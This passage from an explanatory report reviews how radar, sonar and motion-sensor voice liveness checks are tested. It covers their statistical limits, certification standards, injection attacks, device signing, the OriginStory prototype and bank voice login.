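Developers can also tune other settings on the test data. Xu and colleagues set AuthG-Live's two thresholds using all the genuine recordings, apparently including those from the people in the test. They also tried every combination of microphones and kept the one that best detected the same seven attacks. With one microphone fixed, there are 1,716 ways to choose the other six. The chosen layout raised accuracy against the dummy head from 76% to over 96%. Some of this gain is probably real, because microphones behind the ears are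 better placed to detect where a sound comes from, but it needs to be confirmed with attacks that weren't used to choose the layout. Using attacks to choose the layout also weakens the claim that AuthG-Live needs no attack samples.

Testing a system on the same speakers it was trained on can also lower its error rate, because it may have learned details of their voices and bodies. VoxAnchor's main test had this overlap, but its results with new speakers were similar, which suggests that the benefit was small. However, Han and colleagues had everyone read from the same four passages, so even the new speakers were saying familiar sentences.

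The third choice is to test only attackers who do not adapt. VoiceGesture's mimics practised with videos until they felt ready, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe letting them learn from the system's responses. Han and colleagues discuss stronger attacks on VoxAnchor, such as adding a live mimic to a replay or interfering with the radar, but they consider these technically demanding and did not test them. Untested attackers can matter a great deal, since attackers with full knowledge of Ultrasound Watermark's detector fooled it almost every time.

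### What 1,000 failed attacks can rule out

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

A higher success rate would probably have produced at least one success. For other numbers of attacks, 3 divided by the number of attacks is a good approximation of this limit.

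The calculation assumes that each attack provides new evidence. In practice, researchers often record a few people and replay each recording many times. If one person's voice is hard to imitate, 100 attacks on that person may all fail for the same reason. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a test is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 attacks on each of ten people and a ρ of just 0.1, 1,000 attacks are worth about 92. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only ten and the bound is 26%.

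The ten mimics who tried to fool VocalPrint failed in all 500 attempts. The 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate is 0.6% if every attempt was independent, but 26% if each mimic would either always succeed or always fail, because the sample is then effectively ten people instead of 500 attempts.

The same applies to equipment. If three randomly chosen loudspeakers never fool a system, up to 63% of loudspeaker models might still fool it. Attackers also don't choose at random. They can look for a model that works, so the average success rate across models may not be the rate that matters.

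### Why most alarms would be false

Most tests contain roughly as many attacks as genuine attempts, or at least a large share of them. In everyday use, attacks may be rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is an attack and the check makes 1% errors of each kind. In a million attempts:

| | Accepted | Refused with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 999,900 genuine attempts | 989,901 | 9,999 |
| 100 attacks | 1 | 99 |

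Of the 10,098 alarms, 9,999 (about 99%) are false alarms set off by genuine users. Catching the one missed attack would barely change that share. Cutting the false rejection rate to 0.1% would still leave 91% of alarms false. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

In this example, the check still reduces the share of accepted attempts that are attacks from one in 10,000 to about one in 990,000. But an alarm on its own is poor evidence of fraud. Xu and colleagues allow for false alarms by letting a refused user prove their identity another way, such as with a password on a paired phone.

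The example also shows why accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare. The check is 99% accurate, while a program that accepts everyone would be 99.99% accurate.

### Datasets, repeat tests and certificates

There seems to be no widely used public dataset of attacks on radar, sonar or motion-based liveness checks, although a lesser-known one may exist. *A large-scale multimodal dataset of human speech recognition* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest match for radar. The dataset contains about 400 minutes of speech from 20 people, with measurements from two kinds of radar and a laser, and lip positions from a depth camera. The researchers made it for speech recognition and lip reading. It could supply genuine speech for a liveness test, but someone would still have to record the attacks.

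Xu and colleagues list four earlier systems for wearable devices, including VAuth and AirBone, and mark none as open source. They describe AuthGlass as the first open dataset of its kind for smart glasses. In one passage of the 2026 revision, they say the complete dataset is already public, but in a footnote they say they are releasing sample data now and will release the rest once a journal accepts the paper.

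Even a good public dataset would have limits. ISO points out that a small change in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, and that it is generally impractical to store several synchronised sensor signals for later replay. Recordings from one radar could help compare different software for that radar, but would not show how a different radar would perform.

Radar and sonar also seem to lack independent repeat tests. The WavoID team retested VocalPrint, but the two teams share five members, so the retest was not fully independent. A different team tested AirBone in AuthGlass, but used other sensors and attacks.

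Voice systems in general can be certified. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the rules for one scheme, in which accredited laboratories test how well a product recognises its users and resists fakes, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies those that pass. The rules have covered voice attacks since a 2017 draft. In 2021, FIDO introduced limits on the share of attacks of one kind that may succeed, set at 15% or 7% depending on the level of certification. In *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the laboratory iBeta also lists voice among the types of system it tests for resistance to fakes.

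A radar, sonar or motion-based check could therefore go through certification as part of a voice product, but there seems to be no public record of one that has. The limits are surprisingly loose compared with the 1% error rates in research papers. Perhaps professional testers find stronger attacks than researchers do, so a product that passes with a 7% error rate may be no weaker than a prototype with a published rate of 1%.

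### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 asks for

The standard deals with several of these problems directly. Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), a Czech publication that includes the English text, sets out what an evaluator has to do:

- Use a representative set of attack instruments and a representative set of genuine users.
- Define who counts as representative for the intended use, and justify the definition.
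- Describe the product and its settings in full, along with how much the testers knew about its defences.
- State whether the test covered the liveness check alone, the capture of samples, or the whole system including the identity check.

It also recommends enough genuine attempts to satisfy the Rule of 30, under which a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Measuring a false rejection rate of 1% therefore takes about 3,000 genuine attempts. VoiceGesture's 2,100 attempts, with about 26 refusals at the EER, come fairly close, but this rule also assumes independent trials. RadioMic and mmSafe were each tested with only one genuine speaker, so their tests could not represent a population however many samples they contained.

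ISO also defines an error rate based on the most successful type of attack available to someone with a given level of skill and resources. For Ultrasound Watermark, that rate would be the 37% from its worst test rather than the 12% average, provided the attacks need similar skill.

A study that followed the standard would be easier to interpret, but its results still couldn't be ranked directly against those of other studies. ISO warns that error rates from similar tests are not necessarily comparable, and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. A more experienced tester, for example, may find a better attack.

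### Who the tests leave out

The standard also warns against testing only ideal users, for example by excluding everyone whose fingers are not perfectly clean from a fingerprint test. Voice tests often use participants who are easy to recruit. VoiceGesture's participants were all students, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small, young and educated, and that their tests covered only several months.

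AuthGlass's participants were 18 to 42 years old, with an average age of 24.6. All but one were students, 33 of them in engineering or computer science, and 37 of the 42 participants spoke English with a Chinese accent. They sat in a quiet room and were told to pronounce the phrases clearly. WavoID had 100 participants, but the oldest was 47.

A low average error rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of users in 40% of their attempts and everyone else in 0.2% of theirs, its overall false rejection rate is about 1%. Students are not a random sample of users, but even a random sample of 21 people would include nobody from that 2% about two-thirds of the time.

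Certification rules cover some of these differences. The section of the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) on who should take part in attack tests has headings for age, gender and skin tone, but none for speech or voice disorders. Those disorders may well matter more than skin tone for a check that measures how a body produces speech.

The way the sensors work suggests who might have trouble:

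- **People with Parkinson's disease** often speak quietly and move their mouths less. VoiceGesture had higher false acceptance rates for participants with smaller mouth movements, so these users might get less protection as well as more refusals.
- **People who stammer** may repeat sounds or pause within a word, which makes a passphrase harder to match with an enrolled pattern.
- **People with hoarse or breathy voices** may produce weak or irregular throat vibration. The nearest published evidence is mmSafe's lower accuracy when its one speaker had a cold.
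- **People without a larynx** have no vocal folds to measure. Some speak with an electrolarynx, a vibrating device held against the neck, which a radar might mistake for VocalPrint's attack with a vibrating device on a real throat.

People who cannot speak may use a device that speaks for them through a loudspeaker, and a liveness check that works as intended will always reject them.

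## Using these checks in phones, calls and banks

A sensor in a caller's phone can track the caller's mouth movements, but the bank receives only the voice. A traditional phone call carries 8,000 samples of sound a second, enough for frequencies up to 4 kHz. Newer "HD voice" calls usually carry 16,000, which raises the limit to 8 kHz. Neither can carry the echo of a 20 kHz tone or readings from a radar or accelerometer. Ultrasound Watermark hides its evidence in the audible voice instead, but common kinds of compression erase it. So the check normally has to run on the caller's device, and the bank has to decide whether to trust the result.

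### Sending the evidence or only the verdict

An app with an internet connection could send the sensor data separately. The radar that Lenz and colleagues used measured the neck 2,000 times a second. At 16 bits per measurement, that is 32 kilobits a second, half of what a traditional digital phone call uses for the voice.

Raw radar data is far bulkier. In *mmProcess*, a 2025 study of recovering speech by radar, Choi, Kwon and Yoon recorded 384 chirps per frame and sampled each one 128 times on four receivers. That makes 196,608 numbers per frame, so at two bytes per number their 300-frame recordings would fill about 118 MB. The device therefore has to do at least the first stage of processing itself.

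If the phone sends the throat's vibration, the bank can compare it with the voice itself and improve the comparison later without updating anyone's phone. But the bank then holds a body measurement that could identify the customer, as VocalPrint's results suggest. If the phone sends only a yes or no, it reveals much less, but the bank cannot check the answer. The bank has to trust the phone either way, because software that controls the phone could fake the readings as easily as the answer.

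### What a signature proves

A digital signature is the usual way to make a device's report harder to fake. Many phones contain a protected chip that holds a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. A signed liveness report could work like this:

1. The bank sends the phone a random number, c, that it has never used before.
2. The phone records the audio, a, and the sensor data, m, and runs the liveness check, which gives a result, r.
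3. The phone calculates a hash of the recordings, H(a, m). This is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one sample changes.
4. The chip signs the hash, the result and the random number with its secret key, k:

signature = Sign(k; H(a, m), r, c)

The bank uses the public key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, a device with the matching private key signed exactly this report, and the random number shows that the report is not from an earlier call. To check the hash, the bank also needs the audio and the sensor data. If the sensor data stays on the phone, the report needs a separate hash for each, so that the bank can check the audio alone.

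However, the chip signs whatever the phone's software gives it and cannot detect whether the audio came from the microphone or from a file. Even if the whole path from the microphone to the chip is secure, the microphone may have recorded a loudspeaker. In the broadcasting magazine RedTech, Visar Berisha, who leads the OriginStory voice-authentication project, and Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells software for proving where images come from, say they expect device verification to give "meaningful assurance" about audio. They concede that listeners would still not know whether the voice was live.

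US phone companies already sign calls in a similar way. These signatures help show that a call comes from the number on the screen, but they don't identify the speaker.

### Why the sensor data and the audio have to be tied together

In most published tests, the device protects its owner. In bank fraud, the impostor often calls from their own phone and can change its software, so the signing hardware has to resist tampering by the person holding it. A bank could accept reports only from a phone the customer has registered, but an attacker who has infected that phone might still control the audio.

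Suppose an impostor talks into a phone while software replaces their voice with a clone of the customer's. Whether the bank notices depends on what the device compares and signs:

| What the device does | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Signs a report that someone is speaking, separately from the audio | The bank accepts the clone, because someone really is speaking |
| Compares the speech with the body's movement but leaves the audio unsigned | The bank accepts the clone if the swap happens after the comparison |
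| Compares the two and signs the result together with the audio it sends | The bank can detect a later swap, and the comparison may catch an earlier one |

A secure system needs both the comparison, which ties the body to the sound, and the signature, which ties that sound to the call. The comparison is the weaker of the two in published tests, since another speaker's movements often fooled Ultrasound Watermark when they fit the words.

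The second link is difficult in practice because a signature fails if a single bit of the audio changes, and compression changes nearly all of them. The phone would therefore have to sign the audio after compressing it. But phone networks often decompress and recompress a call when they pass it to another network, and the signature then no longer matches, even though the words are the same. An internet call inside the bank's own app avoids this. Noise reduction would also have to happen before signing, in a part of the phone that the attacker cannot alter, because a program allowed to clean up a voice could also replace it.

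### Standards for injection attacks

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), from the European standards body CEN, sets out how to test defences against this kind of attack. It defines an injection attack as replacing the capture device's sample with another before the software extracts features from it. ISO's standards list nine points where an attacker could interfere with a biometric system, and injection happens at the second. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only the first, where someone presents a fake to the sensor.

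CEN distinguishes the method of injection from the "instrument", the data the attacker injects. For voice, the method might be a program that imitates a microphone, and the instrument might be a cloned recording. A product can defend against either. Blocking the program would also stop a genuine recording injected through it. A deepfake detector might detect the clone however it arrived. Evaluators rate each attack by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it takes, and also check that the product still accepts genuine users.

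The specification excludes secure chips and other cryptographic features, so a product could pass without anyone having tested the hardware that signs its reports. That hardware would need a separate evaluation.

CEN approved the specification for provisional use in October 2024. The Swedish standards institute, SIS, lists a newer edition with the same scope, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), approved on 16 February 2026. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2026, according to ISO's project page, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that the committee started from CEN's text and expected to take about three years.

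Andrew Hughes, a member of the ISO committee, told Biometric Update that the project combines the biometrics approach of measuring how often an attack succeeds over many attempts with the information security approach of asking whether an attacker got in. The information security approach seems to suit injection better. If a program can replace the microphone's signal once, it can probably do so every time, so an average error rate would be misleading.

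These rules are not limited to faces. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* notes that injection attacks, and therefore the CEN specification, apply to other biometrics too. But most of the commercial activity concerns remote identity checks, which usually rely on a face:

- Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that certain EU trust service providers, such as companies that issue legally recognised electronic signatures, have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules that cover injection.
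- The face recognition company Idemia Public Security blocked every attack in a laboratory test, according to Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. Few other face recognition companies have confirmed that they meet the standard.
- More independent laboratories now offer such tests, as Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, describes.

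There seems to be no public record of a comparable test of a voice system with a second sensor. ISO has also registered a project on how to measure the performance of deepfake detectors. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal, apparently for the same project, that mentions forged voices as well as forged faces. The ISO project excludes the security of the whole system, so it would not show whether an attacker could bypass the detector.

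### OriginStory's microphone with a radar beside it

OriginStory is probably the most prominent attempt to turn these ideas into a product. Berisha, a professor at Arizona State University, leads it with the radar engineer Daniel Bliss and the speech scientist Julie Liss. ASU News' *ASU researchers develop special microphone to verify human speech* (2024) traces the idea to a news story Berisha read in 2023 about a scammer who phoned a Phoenix-area mother, claimed to have kidnapped her daughter and played a clone of the girl's voice.

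The system places a radar sensor next to a microphone. While someone speaks, the radar measures the vibration of their vocal folds, the movement of their articulators, their breathing and their heartbeat. Software checks whether these signals fit the sound. If they do, it adds a watermark or signature to the audio at the moment of recording, so that a listener's software can later confirm that a person spoke.

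Of the four measurements, heartbeat and breathing show little more than that someone is present, so checking that this person is speaking the words depends on measuring the vocal folds and articulators.

In April 2024, OriginStory was one of three winners of a voice cloning contest that the US Federal Trade Commission held to encourage new ideas. The three shared $35,000. One of the others detects synthetic speech from the sound alone, and the third alters recordings to make them harder to clone. Michigan Public's *The government announced winners of a contest*, an NPR report, says the judges did not test the entries under real-world conditions, so the prize is not evidence that OriginStory works.

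OriginStory's entry originally proposed using sensors "already integrated in many devices", which would have let it spread as software and reach people sooner than new hardware will. But Michigan Public reported at the time that newer iPhones and Android phones did not have these sensors. In November 2025, according to The State Press' *AI or human?* (2025), Berisha described a separate device that might clip onto a computer monitor, and named headsets, phones and laptops as possible later uses. The 2026 RedTech article says OriginStory is still developing its hardware.

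Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, an interview with Berisha, gives the most detail about testing. The team recorded about 100 people, including residents of a retirement community, a more varied group than the student samples used for most of these systems. Berisha reports "strong performance in controlled settings" but gives no figures. The first prototypes are standalone units that work with video call services such as Zoom, and the team was still working to shrink the system and make it run in real time.

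The team does not seem to have published a false acceptance rate, a false rejection rate or any test against replayed, synthetic or mimicked speech. Berisha, Bliss and Liss worked on the 2025 study by Lenz and colleagues, but it included no attacks. It also excluded anyone with a diagnosed speech or respiratory disorder, so it does not show how the method would work for them.

| Developers' claim | Public evidence |
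|---|---|
| Radar picks up a signal related to speech | Supported by 66 people in a sound booth |
| The system can confirm that a live person is speaking | A general statement of good performance, without error rates |
| AI cannot replicate the body signals | No published attack tests |
| The signals do not distinguish one person from another | Doubtful, since VocalPrint and WavoID recognised people using similar signals |
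| The hardware is small and uses little power | No published measurements |

The third claim, that the signals are "impossible for AI to replicate", comes from Prototypes for Humanity, a showcase for university inventions. A voice generator alone has no throat for a radar to measure, but an attacker could combine a generated voice with a physical object or another person's body. VocalPrint sometimes accepted a device vibrating against a real person's throat, and nobody has reported a similar test of OriginStory.

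VoxAnchor, which Han and colleagues built from similar parts, gives a rough idea of what to expect. It worked well up to 50 cm but poorly at 1 m. People at a desk usually sit between those distances from the monitor and turn their heads to look at other things. OriginStory may have better radar or software, but a clip-on device would need to work well in the range where VoxAnchor's performance began to drop.

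ASU News says the biosignals distinguish a human from AI but not one person from another, a claim meant to reassure people about privacy. Even if OriginStory's software ignores the differences between people, the radar may well record them, so privacy depends on what the device stores and sends. Berisha says the raw data never leaves the device.

If the claim is right, it also limits the mark, because a signal that is the same for everybody cannot show who is authorised. In the interview, Berisha looks forward to voice commands that come from "an authorized living human being", but a scammer who speaks live in their own voice would also receive a genuine mark.

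While the hardware is rare, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a recording is fake. If 1% of genuine callers had the hardware and no fake carried a mark, a missing mark would raise the odds that a call was fake by about 1% (a factor of 1 / 0.99). Berisha and Ibrahim suggest starting with broadcasters, who could require the microphones in their own studios. This seems more realistic than starting with the public, because a station would know that every genuine recording should have a mark.

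### Which devices have the sensors

Several of the necessary sensors have reached consumers, but device makers usually keep the detailed readings to themselves:

| Device | Sensor | What an outside app can use |
|---|---|---|
| Most phones | Loudspeaker and microphone | Can often play and record sound near 20 kHz, though quality varies by model |
| Google Pixel 4 phone (2019) | 60 GHz radar for hand gestures | No access to the raw signal |
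| Google Nest Hub, second generation (2021) | 60 GHz radar for sleep tracking | No access to the raw signal |
| Some Amazon Echo speakers | Ultrasound for detecting people | Detection can trigger a household routine, but apps do not receive the echoes |
| Apple AirPods | Accelerometer that detects the wearer's speech | Head movement on supported models, but not the speech vibration |
| Android phones | Accelerometer | Up to 200 readings a second, or more if the app declares a permission |

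Phone sonar is the only method here that an outside developer could offer widely as an app. Google left the radar out of the Pixel 5, so a bank could not have relied on it for long. The makers of smart speakers and earbuds could add liveness checks themselves. The checks would be a fairly natural addition to earbuds, whose accelerometers already help detect when the wearer is talking.

No current consumer product seems to use radar, sonar or a motion sensor to reject spoofed speech. Huawei came close in 2018, when it advertised earbuds with a bone-vibration sensor that could recognise their owner's voice and unlock a phone. It presented this as a way to identify the wearer, and there seem to be no published tests of the earbuds against replayed or cloned speech.

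Other products use similar hardware for simpler tasks. Elliptic Labs' *AI Virtual Human Presence Sensor* software uses a device's existing microphone and loudspeaker to detect whether someone is in front of it, and locks the device when they leave. Like the presence checks for smart speakers, it does not identify who is speaking.

The company Helix says its software can judge whether a voice comes from a person and can run on phones as old as the iPhone 13, according to EconoTimes' *Helix Tests On-Device Voice Checks for Human Verification*, from November 2026. The software appears to check only the sound. Running it on the phone may protect privacy and avoid the damage call compression does to the audio, but it gives the software no evidence about the speaker's body.

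### Battery life and eavesdropping

Power use matters much less for a login than for a long call. Suppose a radar and its software draw 1 watt, and a phone's battery holds 15 watt-hours. A two-second login would use about 0.004% of the battery, while an hour-long call would use nearly 7%. Checking for a second or two every half minute would cut this to well under 1%, but would leave gaps in which an attacker could switch to a cloned voice.

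Little evidence has been published on how much power these checks use. RedTech describes OriginStory's hardware as low-power but gives no figure. Choi and colleagues ran their analysis on a powerful desktop computer. They warn that the processing may be too demanding for low-power devices to do in real time, although they also list modest computing needs as an advantage of their method.

Their study examines a more serious drawback, that a radar able to check speech may also be able to eavesdrop on it. They aimed a 77 GHz car radar, the same model that Lenz and colleagues used, at a loudspeaker playing speech. They converted the changing phase of the echo directly into sound, without a neural network. They moved the radar away in steps of 25 cm and report that the recovered sound was still "practically similar" to the original at 1.5 m.

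This conclusion is stronger than their measurements support. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the original and recovered waveforms, was 0.0197 at 25 cm and below 0.05 at 1.5 m. But when speech is scaled so that its loudest peak is 1, its average squared value is often only a few hundredths, because most of the waveform is far below that peak. In that case, silence would have about as low an error. Choi and colleagues tested a loudspeaker rather than a person, and they report no test of whether a person or a speech recogniser could understand the recovered words.

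RadioMic, which recovered speech more easily from loudspeakers than from a throat, is better evidence of the risk. In a normal video call, the other participants' voices come out of the loudspeaker, so a radar on the monitor might pick up their words more easily than its owner's.

Muting the microphone would not stop the radar, which could keep measuring the throat or a vibrating object nearby. People who press "mute" expect the device to stop listening, so a sensible design would switch off the microphone and radar together and use the same warning light for both.

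Since Android 12, apps have been limited to 200 motion sensor readings a second unless they declare that they need more, and the limit always applies if the user has turned off microphone access for the whole phone. This makes eavesdropping harder, but it also hampers liveness checks like VAuth, which need a much faster sensor to capture the voice.

A company can also harm privacy through what it infers about a speaker. EconoTimes reports that Helix is testing ways to estimate a speaker's age and detect possible signs of distress or intoxication. A bank might have good reasons to look for distress during a suspicious transfer, but a customer who agreed to a fraud check has not clearly agreed to that.

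### NIST's rules

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), published in 2025, set the rules for US federal agencies' online services. Banks do not have to follow them, though many organisations outside government use them as a reference.

NIST's guidelines allow a biometric only in combination with something the user physically has, such as a registered phone or a security key, so a voice match alone cannot log anyone in. NIST's reasons, which apply particularly well to voice, are that a biometric is not a secret and that a comparison gives only a probability that two samples match. NIST also points out that a liveness check helps only if the organisation can trust the sensor and the processing, which is difficult when the result comes from a caller's phone.

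The system must also wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 strangers who make no special effort to imitate the user. A voice system could meet this limit and still be easy to fool with a cloned voice. Cloned voices easily fooled the verifier that Hong and colleagues tested.

### What banks have done

Banks introduced voice login because it is quicker than security questions, whose answers criminals can often buy or guess. Voice cloning has made voice login much less attractive. In November 2024, a BBC reporter used a clone of her own voice to get past the voice checks of two British banks, Santander and Halifax. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had defeated voiceprint authentication and called it "crazy" that some financial institutions still accepted it.

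A successful voice match does not necessarily give a caller full control of an account, since a bank may ask for further proof before it moves money. In the BBC test, the reporter held a phone while a synthetic voice spoke. A sonar check in that phone might have detected that her mouth was not producing the words, but an ordinary call has no way to send that result to the bank's call centre.

A bank that wanted to use a second sensor would probably have to move the call into its own app. The bank would then know which phone was calling and could ask the customer to approve the call with a fingerprint, face or PIN. This approval uses hardware customers already own and gives stronger evidence of identity than any of the sonar or radar checks. The sensor would add evidence about the voice during the conversation, which would help if, for example, a thief took over an unlocked phone after login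 and played cloned speech. It would help less with a common kind of fraud in which a criminal persuades the real customer to make the payment, because that customer is the one speaking.

The checks may be more useful in the other direction, when a customer or an employee needs to know whether a caller is real. Some financial firms are trying a different approach. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World, an identity project that Altman co-founded, made a proof-of-human check for Zoom generally available to business customers in October 2026. World photographs a person's face and irises once with a device called the Orb and issues a digital ID. The first firms to work on the Zoom version include Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Torpey notes that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm have also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest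 is weaker evidence of demand.

Berisha argues that systems like World verify a person once and cannot confirm that they are still present later in a conversation. He describes OriginStory as a complement to these systems, according to Arizona State University. World's iris scan can establish that an ID belongs to one particular person, while OriginStory's radar could check whether a living body is producing the voice. But World's system is already on sale, and OriginStory has not yet published an error rate.
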